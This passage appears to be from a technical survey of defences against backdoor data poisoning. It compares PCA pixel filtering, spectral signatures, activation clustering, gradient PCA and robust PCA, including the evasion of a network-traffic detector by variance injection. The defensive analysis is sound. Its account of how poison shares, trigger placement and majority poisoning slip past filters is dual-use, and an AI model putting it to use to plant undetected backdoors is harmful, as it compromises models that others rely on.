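where N is the Gaussian density, the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and each component has its own mean and covariance. An image goes to whichever component contributes more to p(z). Many other poison detectors use k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre and so works best on round clusters of similar size. A Gaussian mixture can also fit stretched or unequal clusters, which is why Wehbi and colleagues preferred it.

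For the silhouette score, let a be an image's mean distance to the other images in its group and b its mean distance to the images in the other group. Its silhouette value is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the split is the average over all images. The maximum is 1, and a value near 0 means that the two groups run into each other.

A score of 0.9 is a very strict requirement, because an image must typically be ten times as far from the other group as from its own. Two round, two-dimensional Gaussian clusters of equal spread would need centres about 18 standard deviations apart to reach it. Clusters 6 standard deviations apart hardly overlap, but they score only about 0.7.

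Chen and colleagues used the same score on network activations reduced to ten dimensions. Their poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33, and their clean classes scored no more than 0.11. They suggested a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15. Scores from different numbers of dimensions are not strictly comparable, but a cut-off of 0.9 would have rejected all of their splits, including those that separated poisoned from clean samples almost perfectly.

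Such a strict test should rarely raise a false alarm, but it is also likely to leave a poisoned class unfiltered unless the poison is obvious. Wehbi and colleagues do not report how many classes passed the test, so it is unclear how often they filtered a class.

### Two steps that may not work as intended

Wehbi and colleagues describe the harmless trigger as a consistent baseline that makes the classes easier to separate, but it is hard to see how the trigger could help PCA. If the client adds the same pattern p to every image, the mean also shifts by p, so subtracting the mean removes the pattern and leaves the components unchanged. If the harmless trigger instead replaces the pixels beneath it, those pixels become constant and drop out of the analysis. That would remove a little ordinary variation, but it would also hide any part of the attacker's trigger underneath.

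The blurring step raises a similar doubt. To decide which pixels to blur, the software runs PCA again on the suspect images alone and marks the pixels with the largest weights in the leading component. Wehbi and colleagues reason that this component captures the trigger because all the suspect images share it, but PCA finds what varies between images, and a fixed trigger does not vary. Their trigger is half transparent, so it halves the differences between images in the pixels it covers, which cuts the variance there to a quarter. If the suspect group is mostly poisoned images, the marked pixels should therefore tend to miss the trigger. They could include it if the group mixes poisoned and clean images, because the trigger is then present in only some of them.

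Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, start from the opposite premise, that a fixed trigger occupies the pixels that vary least among poisoned images. They first train a small network, just large enough to memorise the trigger, and treat the 20 images it classifies most confidently in each class as probably poisoned. They then look for pixels that strongly influence this network and have low variance across the 20 images. Because the method trains a network, it is not a test on raw inputs alone, but its premise fits a fixed trigger better than FL-PBM's mask does.

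### What FL-PBM achieved

Wehbi and colleagues took the ten largest classes from a German and a Belgian collection of traffic-sign images. Clients trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, for 200 rounds, and 30% of the clients in each round were malicious. Each malicious client put a trigger, a half-transparent triangle with 5-pixel sides, in the corner of 30% to 70% of its images from a source class and relabeled those images as the target class. The attackers used one trigger in some runs and several triggers with the same target in others.

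In the even setting, every client held all ten classes, with 150 German or 30 Belgian images per class. In the uneven setting, each client held three to six classes of varying size. The table's figures without a defense come from round 100 in the first three rows and from early rounds in the others. The figures with FL-PBM come from round 200, except for one clean accuracy from round 100.

| Data and attack | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, FL-PBM | Clean accuracy, FL-PBM |
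|---|---|---|---|
| German, even, one trigger | above 90% | about 5% | above 93% |
| German, even, several triggers | above 90% | below 5% | above 93% |
| German, uneven, one trigger | about 100% | about 0% | about 90% |
| German, uneven, several triggers | above 90% | near 0% | above 86% |
| Belgian, even, one trigger | above 80% | about 0% | above 97% (round 100) |
| Belgian, even, several triggers | above 80% | near 0% | above 96% |
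| Belgian, uneven, one trigger | above 90% | 0% | 89% |
| Belgian, uneven, several triggers | above 90% | near 0% | about 86% |

The defence seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. At round 100, the undefended models in the first three rows had clean accuracies of about 91%, 93% and 90%, compared with above 90%, 90% and 85% for the defended models. Two other defences, which act on the model or its updates instead of the images, did worse on the evenly divided German data. At round 100, the attack success rate was about 60% with one and 20% to 30% with the other.

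These are good results for the pipeline, but weak evidence about PCA. Wehbi and colleagues report no true or false positive rates, and they did not test removal without blurring or blurring without removal. The filter may have caught nearly all the poisoned images, or it may have caught only some, with the blurring and the updates from honest clients weakening the backdoor enough to produce the same results. Discarding the same number of images at random, or blurring without PCA, would have been a useful control.

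They also argue for using PCA by citing Tran and colleagues for the claim that poisoned samples have distinct spectral characteristics "in feature space". Tran and colleagues found those characteristics in a trained network's representations but reported that poisoned samples lacked them at the pixel level.

### The negative result on CIFAR-10 pixels

Tran and colleagues scored 5,000 correctly labelled images and 500 poisoned ones by projecting each onto the leading principal component of the pixel values. They found that the two sets of scores overlapped too much to separate the poisoned images from the rest, and they attributed this to the high variance of the images. Their triggers were a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape.

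Training programs often flip and shift images to add variety, which would have moved the trigger. Tran and colleagues therefore repeated the test without those changes, and the signal was still too weak. They give no error rates for the test on pixels, so it is unclear how far the method fell short.

The mixture formula from the previous section suggests that a one-pixel trigger adds far less variance to raw images than ordinary differences in brightness do. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If overall brightness varies between images so that all the values rise and fall together with a standard deviation of 0.1, this alone produces a variance of 3,072 × 0.1² ≈ 31 along one direction. A trigger that changes one pixel can alter three values by at most 1 each, so its squared mean shift is at most 3. With 500 poisoned images among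 5,500, it adds a variance of no more than 0.25.

The poisoning in FL-PBM produces a stronger signal. In the even setting, relabelling 30% to 70% of one source class would add 45 to 105 poisoned images to 150 clean ones, making 23% to 41% of the target class poisoned. The triangle covers about 15 pixels, or 45 values, and at half opacity it can change each value by at most 0.5. The squared mean shift is therefore at most about 11, which adds a variance of at most 2.0 to 2.7, depending on the poison share. This is roughly ten times the variance from the single pixel, but less than a tenth of the variance from brightness in this example.

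Based on these rough numbers, the trigger would not determine the leading component in either experiment. If PCA did separate the poisoned traffic signs, something other than the triangle probably helped.

### Which differences could explain the conflict

Of the possible explanations, the sources directly test only the poison share. Chen and colleagues clustered raw MNIST digits as a baseline for their method. The trigger was a fixed pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner. They reduced each class to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, then split it in two with k-means. Independent component analysis is designed to find statistically independent directions instead of those with the largest variance.

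They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the fraction of poisoned samples found with the fraction of flagged samples that are poisoned. With 10% of each class poisoned, the F1 score was 15.8%, and for four of the ten digits it was below 1%. With 33% poisoned, the F1 score rose to 86.4%. The images and the type of trigger were the same, so the increase came from the larger share of poisoned samples. However, the method was not PCA, and the digits are small greyscale images on a plain background.

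PCA did not reliably separate poisoned traffic signs from clean ones in raw images, even when a large share of the class was poisoned. In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) reduced raw images from a German traffic sign collection with PCA and split them with k-means. They poisoned 33% of the "speed limit 80" class by adding a 3-by-3-pixel sticker to "speed limit 50" signs and relabelling them as "speed limit 80". Although the defender knew which class to examine, the clustering found only 52% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 28% of the clean ones.

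This test is the closest to FL-PBM, with images from the same collection and a similar share of them poisoned, and the filter did only somewhat better than chance. After the flagged group was removed, about 25% of the remaining images in the class would still have been poisoned. In the same study, poisoning 2% of the class produced an attack success rate of 100%, so the backdoor would almost certainly have survived. A filter this weak could explain FL-PBM's results only if the blurring contributed a great deal.

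K-means is probably not the main reason for the failure. When Schulth and colleagues applied it to a trained network's activations instead of the pixels, it found 91% of the poison in an attack with the same settings.

| Study | Images | Poison share of the class | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 9% | Pixel, X or L | Scores overlap |
| Chen and colleagues | MNIST | 10% | Fixed corner pattern | F1 score of 16% |
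| Chen and colleagues | MNIST | 33% | Fixed corner pattern | F1 score of 86% |
| Schulth and colleagues | German traffic signs | 33% | Sticker in varying positions | 52% of poisoned and 28% of clean images flagged |
| Wehbi and colleagues | German and Belgian traffic signs | 23% to 41% (estimate, even setting) | Fixed corner triangle | Attack success of 0% to about 5% after removal and blurring |

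The other explanations are hypotheses, since none of these studies varied them separately on raw images.

The position of the trigger plausibly affects whether PCA can detect it. Schulth and colleagues placed each sticker at random within a central window of 10 by 15 pixels. If every position was equally likely, the sticker covered any given pixel in fewer than 9% of the poisoned images, and its squared mean shift was about a fourteenth of what a fixed sticker would produce. The rest of its effect was spread over many directions, where PCA is unlikely to detect it. Wehbi and colleagues kept their triangle in a corner. However, a fixed position cannot be sufficient for detection, because the test on CIFAR-10 failed even with one.

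Larger triggers are probably also easier for PCA to detect, because the squared shift grows with the number of altered pixels. More varied images should make detection harder. Traffic signs fill most of the frame and have standard designs, while a CIFAR-10 class contains animals or vehicles in many poses against many backgrounds. This difference would favour FL-PBM over the CIFAR-10 test, but it cannot explain why PCA failed for Schulth and colleagues on the same kind of sign.

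The filter might also have been detecting the mislabelled object rather than the trigger. A round sign labelled as a triangular one differs from the rest of its class in hundreds of pixels, possibly a much larger shift than any sticker produces. This would fit with the filter failing on the German signs, where the source and target signs differed in a single digit, and succeeding on MNIST at a 33% share, where each poisoned image showed a different numeral from the rest of its class. Wehbi and colleagues do not name their source and target classes, so their results cannot confirm it. If this explanation is right, the filter would do badly against clean-label attacks.

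The harmless trigger is the only component unique to FL-PBM. Nobody has tested the pipeline without it, and the argument above gives little reason to expect it to matter.

### Is the larger cluster always the clean one?

Splitting a class into two groups does not show which group is poisoned, so FL-PBM treats the smaller one as poisoned. This assumes that the attacker has poisoned less than half of the images with a given label, which is usually reasonable for a dataset pooled from many sources, since an attacker who supplied most of a class would be easier to notice.

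A malicious client in federated learning, however, controls its whole dataset. In the uneven German setting, classes ranged from 100 to 200 images. A client with 100 clean images of the target class and 200 of the source class could relabel 70% of the source images as the target class. The target class would then contain 140 poisoned images and 100 clean ones, making it 58% poisoned. Even if PCA separated the two groups perfectly, the rule would discard the clean images and keep the poisoned ones. The reported attack success rates were near zero, which suggests that this was rare or that other clients diluted the effect.

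The opposite error occurs when a class contains no poison. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which works on medical images and network activations, points out that k-means with two clusters always returns two clusters. It therefore flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class. This rule might still flag clean data, because Chen and colleagues saw clean classes split as unevenly as 70 to 30. It would also miss poison at the upper end of FL-PBM's range, where the poisoned share can exceed 40%. With a silhouette test like FL-PBM's, the decision to remove a group doesn't depend on size, but the choice of which group to remove still does.

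An alternative is to judge clusters by their tightness. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) sorts suspicious training texts into up to ten clusters and treats the loosest one as clean, regardless of its size. The reasoning is that poisoned examples share the same malicious output and so resemble one another more than ordinary responses do. This rule does not need a clean majority, but it could fail on a dataset where many legitimate answers are short and repetitive.

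### Tables, text and other image features

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test PCA itself on inputs without first passing them through a model trained on the suspect data. *SCR* (2026) plots CIFAR-10 features in two dimensions using PCA, with 10% of the target class poisoned, and the clean and poisoned samples overlap. The plot only illustrates the problem, and the paper's detector instead compares each sample with trusted clean examples. The samples could still differ along a third component, so the overlap is weaker evidence against PCA than a failed detection test would be.

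The nearest equivalent on tabular data is *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), which applied the outlier score of Tran and colleagues to 32 features of the software files in a malware classifier's training set. The results were weak. Noise in the estimated covariance is unlikely to be the cause, since there were many thousands of files and only 32 dimensions. The poison more probably added too little variance.

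In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) also ran the score on 32 features, but the detection rates they report are for Isolation Forest, which looks for points that random cuts easily separate from the rest. It found nearly all of the poison or almost none, depending largely on how unusual the altered values were. In *CatBack* (2025), Isolation Forest found no poisoned rows in two other tables with 2% of the data poisoned. These results do not measure PCA's performance, but they show that poison can be hard to detect even in a table with few columns.

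Work on text has mostly used methods other than PCA. The study that keeps the loosest cluster represents each response by its word frequencies, with more weight on words that are rare in the collection, and then applies k-means. *A Chaos Driven Metric for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2025) passes text features through a chaotic transformation and plots them with UMAP, a non-linear alternative to PCA. Both studies suggest that fixed features can carry traces of a backdoor, but neither tests whether the leading principal component would reveal them.

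Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) followed FL-PBM with *SCRUB-FL* three months later. *SCRUB-FL* describes defences applied before training as "inherently static", because they filter the data once and cannot respond to attacks that change between rounds. In the newer system, each client trains its local model first, then looks for suspicious samples in that model's activations instead of in the pixels.

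## Experiments on learned representations

In raw pixels, a small trigger adds little variance compared with brightness, pose and background. In the internal activations of a network trained on the same images, the trigger can add more variance than they do. The network can learn to ignore brightness, which usually doesn't help predict the label, but it needs the trigger to fit the labels of the poisoned samples. PCA on the activations may therefore find poison that PCA on the pixels misses.

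### Why training amplifies the trigger

Tran and colleagues offer the intuition that a trigger by itself strongly indicates the target class, so training should strengthen whatever part of the representation responds to it. In *Poison as a Cure*, Chan and Ong (2019) construct a small example that shows how large this effect could be.

In one example, each sample has d ordinary features with a variance of 1. Their mean is +η in the positive class and −η in the negative class, so each feature weakly predicts the class. One more feature, x₁, has the same distribution in both classes, so it doesn't help predict the class. The attacker takes samples that look negative, sets x₁ to a fixed value ψ and labels them positive.

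The network averages the ordinary features, which gives about −η for a poisoned sample. It also has a neuron that responds only when x₁ exceeds a threshold c. If w is the weight this neuron gives to x₁, the network assigns the poisoned sample to the positive class when

w(ψ − c) > η

Each ordinary feature has a weight of only 1/d in the average, so the weight on the trigger must be more than ηd/(ψ − c) times as large. To classify clean samples with 99.8% accuracy, the network needs η to be about 3/√d or more, so the ratio is at least 3√d/(ψ − c). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. With that many ordinary features and a trigger one standard deviation above the threshold, the ratio is at least about 166.

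Chan and Ong chose these weights by hand, and a real network combines pixels in far more complicated ways. But the variance added by the trigger grows with the square of the mean shift, so making the shift even ten times larger would multiply that variance by a hundred.

In a dirty-label attack, poisoned samples differ from the target class's clean samples in their original class as well as in the trigger. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. In the trained network's activations, the poisoned digits lay close to genuine 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from one another. The network had to separate 4s from 7s to classify clean digits, but not 7s from 8s. Clean-label attacks lack this difference in original class because their poisoned samples already belong to the target class.

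To filter on learned representations, the defender must first train a model on the poisoned data, which produces a backdoored model that nobody should deploy. The filter also depends on the network having learned the backdoor.

### The spectral signatures algorithm

Tran and colleagues call the trace that poison leaves in the covariance of the representations a "spectral signature". Their filter works as follows.

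1. Train a network on the whole suspect training set.
2. Group the training samples by their given class labels.
3. For each class, run its samples through the network and record the learned representation of each one at a chosen layer.
4. Subtract the class mean from every representation.
5. Find the leading component of the centred representations.
6. Give each sample an outlier score, its squared projection on that component.
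7. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times the largest number that the defender thinks the attacker could have poisoned.
8. Pool the remaining samples from all the classes and retrain the network from a new random initialisation.

The last step starts again from random weights because the old ones contain the backdoor.

The leading principal component of the representations clearly separated clean images from poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues also tried two simpler scores on the same representations, the length of each vector and its projection on a random direction. Clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially when scored by length, and the random projection was no better.

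### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments used a ResNet, a common type of image-recognition network, and eight pairs of source and target classes. For each pair, the researchers generated triggers with a random shape, position and colour. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the target class, which they describe as 5% and 10%. The table shows some of the attacks that used 250 images. Its last column shows how often a network trained only on clean data gave the triggered images the target label.

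| Target class | Attack success before filtering | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 of 250 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Cat (a different source class) | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |

Retraining removed the backdoor in all 36 ResNet experiments, with the final attack success rate never more than 1.5 percentage points above the clean network's rate. This includes the attack on the "bird" class, where 57 poisoned images remained. That attack's trigger was hard to learn, since even 250 examples had produced a success rate of only 74%. The remaining 57 were evidently too few for the network to learn it.

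The filter did best against the strongest backdoors. Of the 18 attacks with 250 images, 12 had a success rate above 95%, and the filter left at most one poisoned image in each. The other six had success rates below 90%, and the filter left between 1 and 57. Amplification would produce this pattern, because a network that has only half learned a trigger would tend to represent it less prominently. The pattern also suggests a weakness, since the filter missed the most poison when the backdoor worked three times out of four, which is still dangerous.

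The results were similar on VGG, an older network design. Because 250 poisoned images were often too few to install a backdoor, the researchers report only attacks with 10% poison. In the three weakest attacks, with success rates between 82.9% and 89.8%, 9 to 23 poisoned images remained, compared with at most two in each of the others.

The separability lemma requires the poison's mean shift to be large relative to the clean data's variance, so a more varied class should be harder to filter. The paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected that a legitimate class can also contain subpopulations, such as bears, dogs and cats in a class of mammals.

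Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets". They ran eight attacks that labelled altered images of cars as pets, and the filter removed every poisoned image each time. They ran another eight that labelled altered images of pets as cars, and the filter left at most six poisoned images in each.

This result is encouraging, but the test may be easier than it looks. Once cats and dogs share the label "pets", the network no longer has to distinguish them and may place them close together. The merged class would then have more varied pixels but not more varied representations. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their merged digits. A harder test would use a class whose subgroups the network keeps apart even though they share a label.

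### How much clean data the filter discards

The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the algorithm removes the same number of images from every class. With an assumed limit of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At most 250 of these are poisoned, so it discards at least 3,500 clean images, or 7% of the clean training set. With a limit of 500, it discards at least 7,000 clean images, or 14%.

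| Assumed and actual poison | Removed per class | Removed in total | Clean images lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 375 | 3,750 | 3,500 |
| 500 | 750 | 7,500 | 7,000 |

Most of the clean images removed come from the nine classes that contain no poison. If the defender knew the target class and removed 375 images from it alone, only 125 of them would be clean.

Accuracy on the clean test set hardly changed. The retrained ResNets scored about 92% to 93%, while a network trained on the full clean set scored 92.67%. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 clean images per class, many of them similar, which may be why removing some did little harm. In an unpoisoned class, the leading component follows some natural variation, and the filter removes the images at its extremes rather than a random sample. If these belong to a rare subgroup, the network could get worse at recognising that subgroup with almost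 no effect on its overall accuracy. Tran and colleagues don't report accuracy by subgroup.

The amount of clean data lost also depends on the defender's guess at the maximum number of poisoned samples. If the guess is twice the true number, the filter discards roughly twice as much clean data as necessary. If it is less than two thirds of the true number, the filter can't remove all the poison even when it ranks every sample correctly.

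The poison share of the whole training set is also easy to confuse with that of one class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) uses separate terms for the two. With 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the overall share is 0.5%. A defender who applied that figure to each class would remove about 39 images from the target class, less than a sixth of the number poisoned.

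A software default can cause the opposite error. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source security library that began at IBM, includes the spectral signatures filter in its poison-detection module, *art.defences.detector.poison*. The filter's default expected poison share is 0.33 and its default multiplier is 1.5. Applied to each class, these settings would flag 49.5% of the training data, so a user who didn't change them could throw away about half of an almost clean dataset.

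### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues published activation clustering, a different filter for learned representations, in the same year. It splits each class into two groups and checks whether one of them looks poisoned, so it doesn't have to remove a fixed quota of examples from every class.

The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records each sample's activations in the last hidden layer. For each class, the defender then reduces the activations to ten dimensions and divides them into two clusters with k-means. Results were about the same with six or fourteen dimensions. K-means was faster and more accurate than the three other clustering methods tested, which included Gaussian mixtures.

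Because k-means splits clean classes too, Chen and colleagues propose three ways to judge the clusters:

- **Relative size.** If the attacker can poison at most p% of a class, a cluster with no more than about p% of its samples is suspect. Clean classes tend to split more evenly.
- **Silhouette score.** If the score is high, the smaller cluster is suspect.
- **Retraining.** Remove a cluster, train a new network without it, and use that network to classify the removed samples. Let l be the number that receive their given label and p the number that receive the most common other label. If l/p is below 1, the cluster is probably poisoned, and the most common other label is probably the source class.

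Retraining worked best. In ten comparisons, l/p was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. The advantage was clearest in a class of warning signs, where altered stop and speed-limit signs made up 30% of the samples. The silhouette score was 0.09 with or without the poison. The clusters split 29% to 71% with the poison and 45% to 55% without it. A size limit of 30% would have caught this poison, but it would also have flagged some clean digit classes, which split 30% to 70%. The retraining ratio l/p, by contrast, was 0 with the poison and 5.83 without it. The drawback is that retraining requires an extra training run.

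The clusters themselves were almost perfect:

| Data | Poison share of the examined class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10% | F1 score of 99.96% |
| American traffic signs | 15% and 33% | F1 score of 100% |
| Film reviews | 10% | F1 score of 100% |

On MNIST, results at poison shares of 15% and 33% were nearly identical to those at 10%. The same clustering had largely failed on raw digits at the 10% share, so the improvement came from the trained network. F1 scores were at least 99.68% even with merged classes and poison from several sources.

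The film reviews also show how an analyst could check a suspect cluster. One of the two clusters of reviews labeled negative contained 479 texts. Software that lists the main topics in a set of texts found the attacker's signature in this cluster, along with "good", "fun" and "funni", the stem of "funny". A reader who opened a few of the texts would find positive reviews with a strange word at the end.

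After finding the poison, the defender can correct its labels instead of deleting it. On MNIST with 33% poison, Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their source labels and continued training the model on them. This took 14 passes through the repaired samples, whereas retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. The repair reduced the error rate in each of the ten classes, measured on clean and poisoned digits together, from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

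These are easy datasets, and poison made up a large share of the class in every attack. On the traffic signs, the researchers couldn't install a backdoor with 10% poison or less. Their results are therefore little evidence about attacks with small poison shares, which are the hardest for variance-based methods to detect.

### Why independent components worked better

Chen and colleagues found independent component analysis (ICA) more effective than PCA for reducing the activations to ten dimensions, but they give no figures for the difference. PCA still worked to some extent, since their plots of the first three principal components show the poisoned and clean samples in two distinct groups.

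FastICA, the usual algorithm, starts with PCA. It keeps the leading components, rescales them to equal variance, and then rotates them to make them as independent as possible. K-means depends only on the distances between points, which a rotation doesn't change. If Chen and colleagues used this algorithm and kept the same number of components for PCA and ICA, the rescaling must account for the whole difference.

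Rescaling matters because k-means looks for the split that removes the most variance. Cutting a Gaussian cloud in half through its mean removes 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance along the direction of the cut. Separating poisoned from clean samples removes ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖². If λ₁ is the largest variance among the other directions, k-means will tend to find the poison only when

ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² > 0.64 λ₁

Suppose that 10% of a class is poisoned and that the clean data is Gaussian, with variance 1 along the mean shift Δ and 25 along some other direction. Splitting the class in half along that other direction removes about 64% of the variance there. Without rescaling, separating the poisoned examples from the clean ones removes more variance than this only if ‖Δ‖ is above about 13.3. After rescaling, every direction has a total variance of 1, and separating the poisoned examples removes ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² / (1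 + ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖²) of the variance along the shift, where ε is the poisoned fraction. This exceeds 64% when ‖Δ‖, measured before rescaling, is above about 4.4.

ICA's advantage therefore suggests that the poison was in the first ten components but often not in the leading one. A filter that scores samples only on the leading component would work poorly on such data. The rescaling leaves no leading component, so it would not help that filter, but k-means can work without one.

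The same calculation implies that activation clustering should split a clean, roughly Gaussian class near the middle, as it did for most of the clean classes. The calculation also shows why a small poison share is a serious obstacle, since at 1% the shift must be about 13 standard deviations even after rescaling.

Software packages differ on the dimension-reduction step, so two studies of "activation clustering" may have used different methods. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lets the user choose PCA, FastICA or t-SNE, a non-linear method intended mainly for plots. TrojanVision's *training_filtering* module, part of a library of backdoor attacks and defences, also offers PCA but uses FastICA with ten dimensions by default. BackdoorBench's *defense.ac*, from a toolkit for comparing defences, uses PCA. A poor result from the PCA version may understate what the original method can do.

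### PCA on input gradients

The trigger also affects the network's input gradient, which measures how much the training error would change if each pixel changed slightly, and so has the same dimensions as the image. In Chan and Ong's small example, the neuron that responds to x₁ is active only for poisoned samples, so the gradient at x₁ is very large for them and zero for most clean samples. In real networks, individual gradients are too noisy for this effect to be visible by eye, so Chan and Ong use PCA to extract the common pattern.

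They model the gradient z of a sample from the target class as

z = θμ + g

where μ is the pattern caused by the trigger and g is random noise. The value of θ is 1 for a poisoned sample and 0 for a clean one. If the noise has the same variance η in every direction, the second-moment matrix is

E[zzᵀ] = εμμᵀ + ηI

Its top eigenvector is μ, with eigenvalue ε‖μ‖² + η, and all the other eigenvalues are η, so the poison pattern is the leading direction for any poison share above zero. This result depends mainly on the assumption of equal noise, which rules out the high-variance directions that hide poison in other settings. Chan and Ong also prove an upper bound on the number of misclassified samples, but it contains unspecified constants and assumes that every gradient has length 1. Under that assumption, the length of μ can't exceed 1, so their observation that the errors vanish as μ grows without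 limit has no practical application.

The experiments are stronger than the theory. Chan and Ong trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with nine pairs of classes. For each pair, they relabelled 10% of the source class as the target class and either altered a single pixel or blended in a whole image at 20% opacity. Their filter computes the gradients for each class, subtracts the mean, finds the leading principal component and fits two Gaussian distributions to the projections. It picks the class whose two distributions lie furthest apart as the target, which was correct in all 18 experiments. To find the source, it recomputes the gradients as if each of the other classes in turn were the correct label, and picks the class that gives the strongest signal. This was also correct every time.

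The new filter caught more poisoned images than activation clustering and flagged far fewer clean ones. The averages in this table cover the nine pairs.

| Trigger and method | Average true positive rate | Lowest true positive rate | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended image, input gradients | 93% | 87% | 0.8% |
| Blended image, activation clustering | 61% | 6% | 28% |
| Single pixel, input gradients | 95% | 84% | 0.8% |
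| Single pixel, activation clustering | 75% | 25% | 25% |

For one pair of classes, activation clustering found 45% of the poisoned images and flagged 50% of the clean ones, as would be expected if k-means had split the class in half along some natural variation. Chan and Ong suggest that CIFAR-10 classes such as cats and dogs resemble each other more than digits or traffic signs do, which would make the poisoned activations closer to the clean ones.

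The only comparison between the gradient method and spectral signatures is of the final attack success rate for the single-pixel trigger. The rate was between 0% and 6.1% after the full gradient defence, which also corrects the labels and adds the extracted pattern to images from other classes, and between 0% and 7.2% with spectral signatures. The gradient method did better on six pairs and worse on two, so the two defences were about equally effective. The gradient method's task was harder because it didn't use an assumed poison share.

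The gradient's leading component can be displayed as an image, so an analyst can inspect it visually, unlike a direction in a hidden layer. In these experiments, it resembled the trigger. However, every poisoned image had the trigger in the same place. A trigger whose position varied between images would spread its effect over many pixels of the gradient, much as it does in raw images.

### Which layer to examine

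Poison may stand out in one layer of a network and not in another. Tran and colleagues report that their filter worked on many of the later layers. They chose the second-to-last residual unit, a block of layers near the end of the ResNet, because the filter removed the most poisoned images there on average. That choice requires knowing which images are poisoned, so their published results may be slightly better than a defender could expect. Chen and colleagues used the last hidden layer. On MNIST, adding earlier layers made detection worse, which they attribute to the simple visual features in those layers, which carry little information about the poison.

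The last layers do not always separate poisoned samples from clean ones best. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, examined six attacks on two datasets with two types of network. At each layer, they averaged the representations of clean samples from the target class and measured the cosine similarity between that average and the representations of other samples. The gap between clean and poisoned samples usually grew through the network, peaked in the second half, and then shrank.

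The shrinking makes sense because the network has to give both groups the same label. In the early layers, it has not yet amplified the trigger. By the final layers, it may have moved the poisoned samples very close to the clean ones. With German traffic signs and a simple patch trigger, the two groups were nearly indistinguishable in the last layer before the classifier and overlapped in a PCA plot of that layer.

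Activation clustering did much worse on the traffic signs than on CIFAR-10 in the same study. On average, it caught 97% of poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and 25% on the signs, with false positive rates of 32% and 12%. The choice of layer is a plausible cause, and Jebreel and colleagues report that choosing a better layer can improve existing detectors. Their own detector caught 98% and 100% on the two datasets, but it also had verified clean samples to compare against, so its advantage can't be attributed to the layer alone.

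Jebreel and colleagues locate the best layer by finding where clean samples move most towards their class average. The widest gap was very likely to be in that layer or one of the two before it. The procedure needs no poison labels but does need a few clean samples from each class. A defender without clean samples could try using the whole suspect class, since most of it is normally clean, but Jebreel and colleagues did not test this.

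## Experiments with robust covariance estimates

A defender must fit PCA to data the attacker has altered, so the poisoned samples influence the components. This influence helps the outlier score of Tran and colleagues only when the poison adds enough variance to outweigh natural variation. A minority of bad samples cannot change robust estimates of the mean and covariance much. Researchers first used robust methods to protect a PCA detector from poisoning, and later to make the trace of a backdoor easier to find.

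### Poisoning a PCA detector for network traffic

One widely studied detector of attacks on computer networks runs PCA on a week of traffic measurements and treats the first four components as normal. It raises an alarm when a new measurement has a large residual, the part outside those components. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies what happens when an attacker contaminates the week of training data.

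The attacker plans to flood a victim with traffic. During the training week, they send extra traffic of varying volume along the same route. This adds variance in the direction of the route, so the normal components turn towards it. The later flood leaves only a small residual.

The same group had measured the effect a year earlier on Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes, in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008). After training on clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. An average of 4% more traffic on the poisoned route doubled that rate, and 10% more raised it to 24%. When the attacker increased the volume by 5% a week for three weeks, half of the attacks went undetected. Keeping more components did not help, which makes sense because a larger normal subspace is more likely to include the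 attacker's direction.

The 2009 work replaced PCA with a robust version that looks for the direction with the largest median absolute deviation instead of the largest variance. For a set of projections r₁, …, r_T, this is

MAD = median |rₜ − median(r)|

A single value far from the rest can increase the variance without limit, but it barely changes the MAD. An attacker would need to control half of the values to make the MAD arbitrarily large. The robust detector also centres the data on a kind of median and uses medians to set its alarm threshold. It performed about as well as ordinary PCA when trained on clean data, and missed roughly half as many attacks when trained on poisoned data. *Integrity Attack Case Study*, a later account by Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), adds that the robust detector kept a much lower false positive rate under poisoning.

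Robust PCA would probably make the spectral signatures filter worse, because that filter needs a component that the poison has moved. The defender can still use a robust covariance estimate to measure how much clean samples vary in each direction, then divide this variation out before running ordinary PCA.

### The steps of SPECTRE

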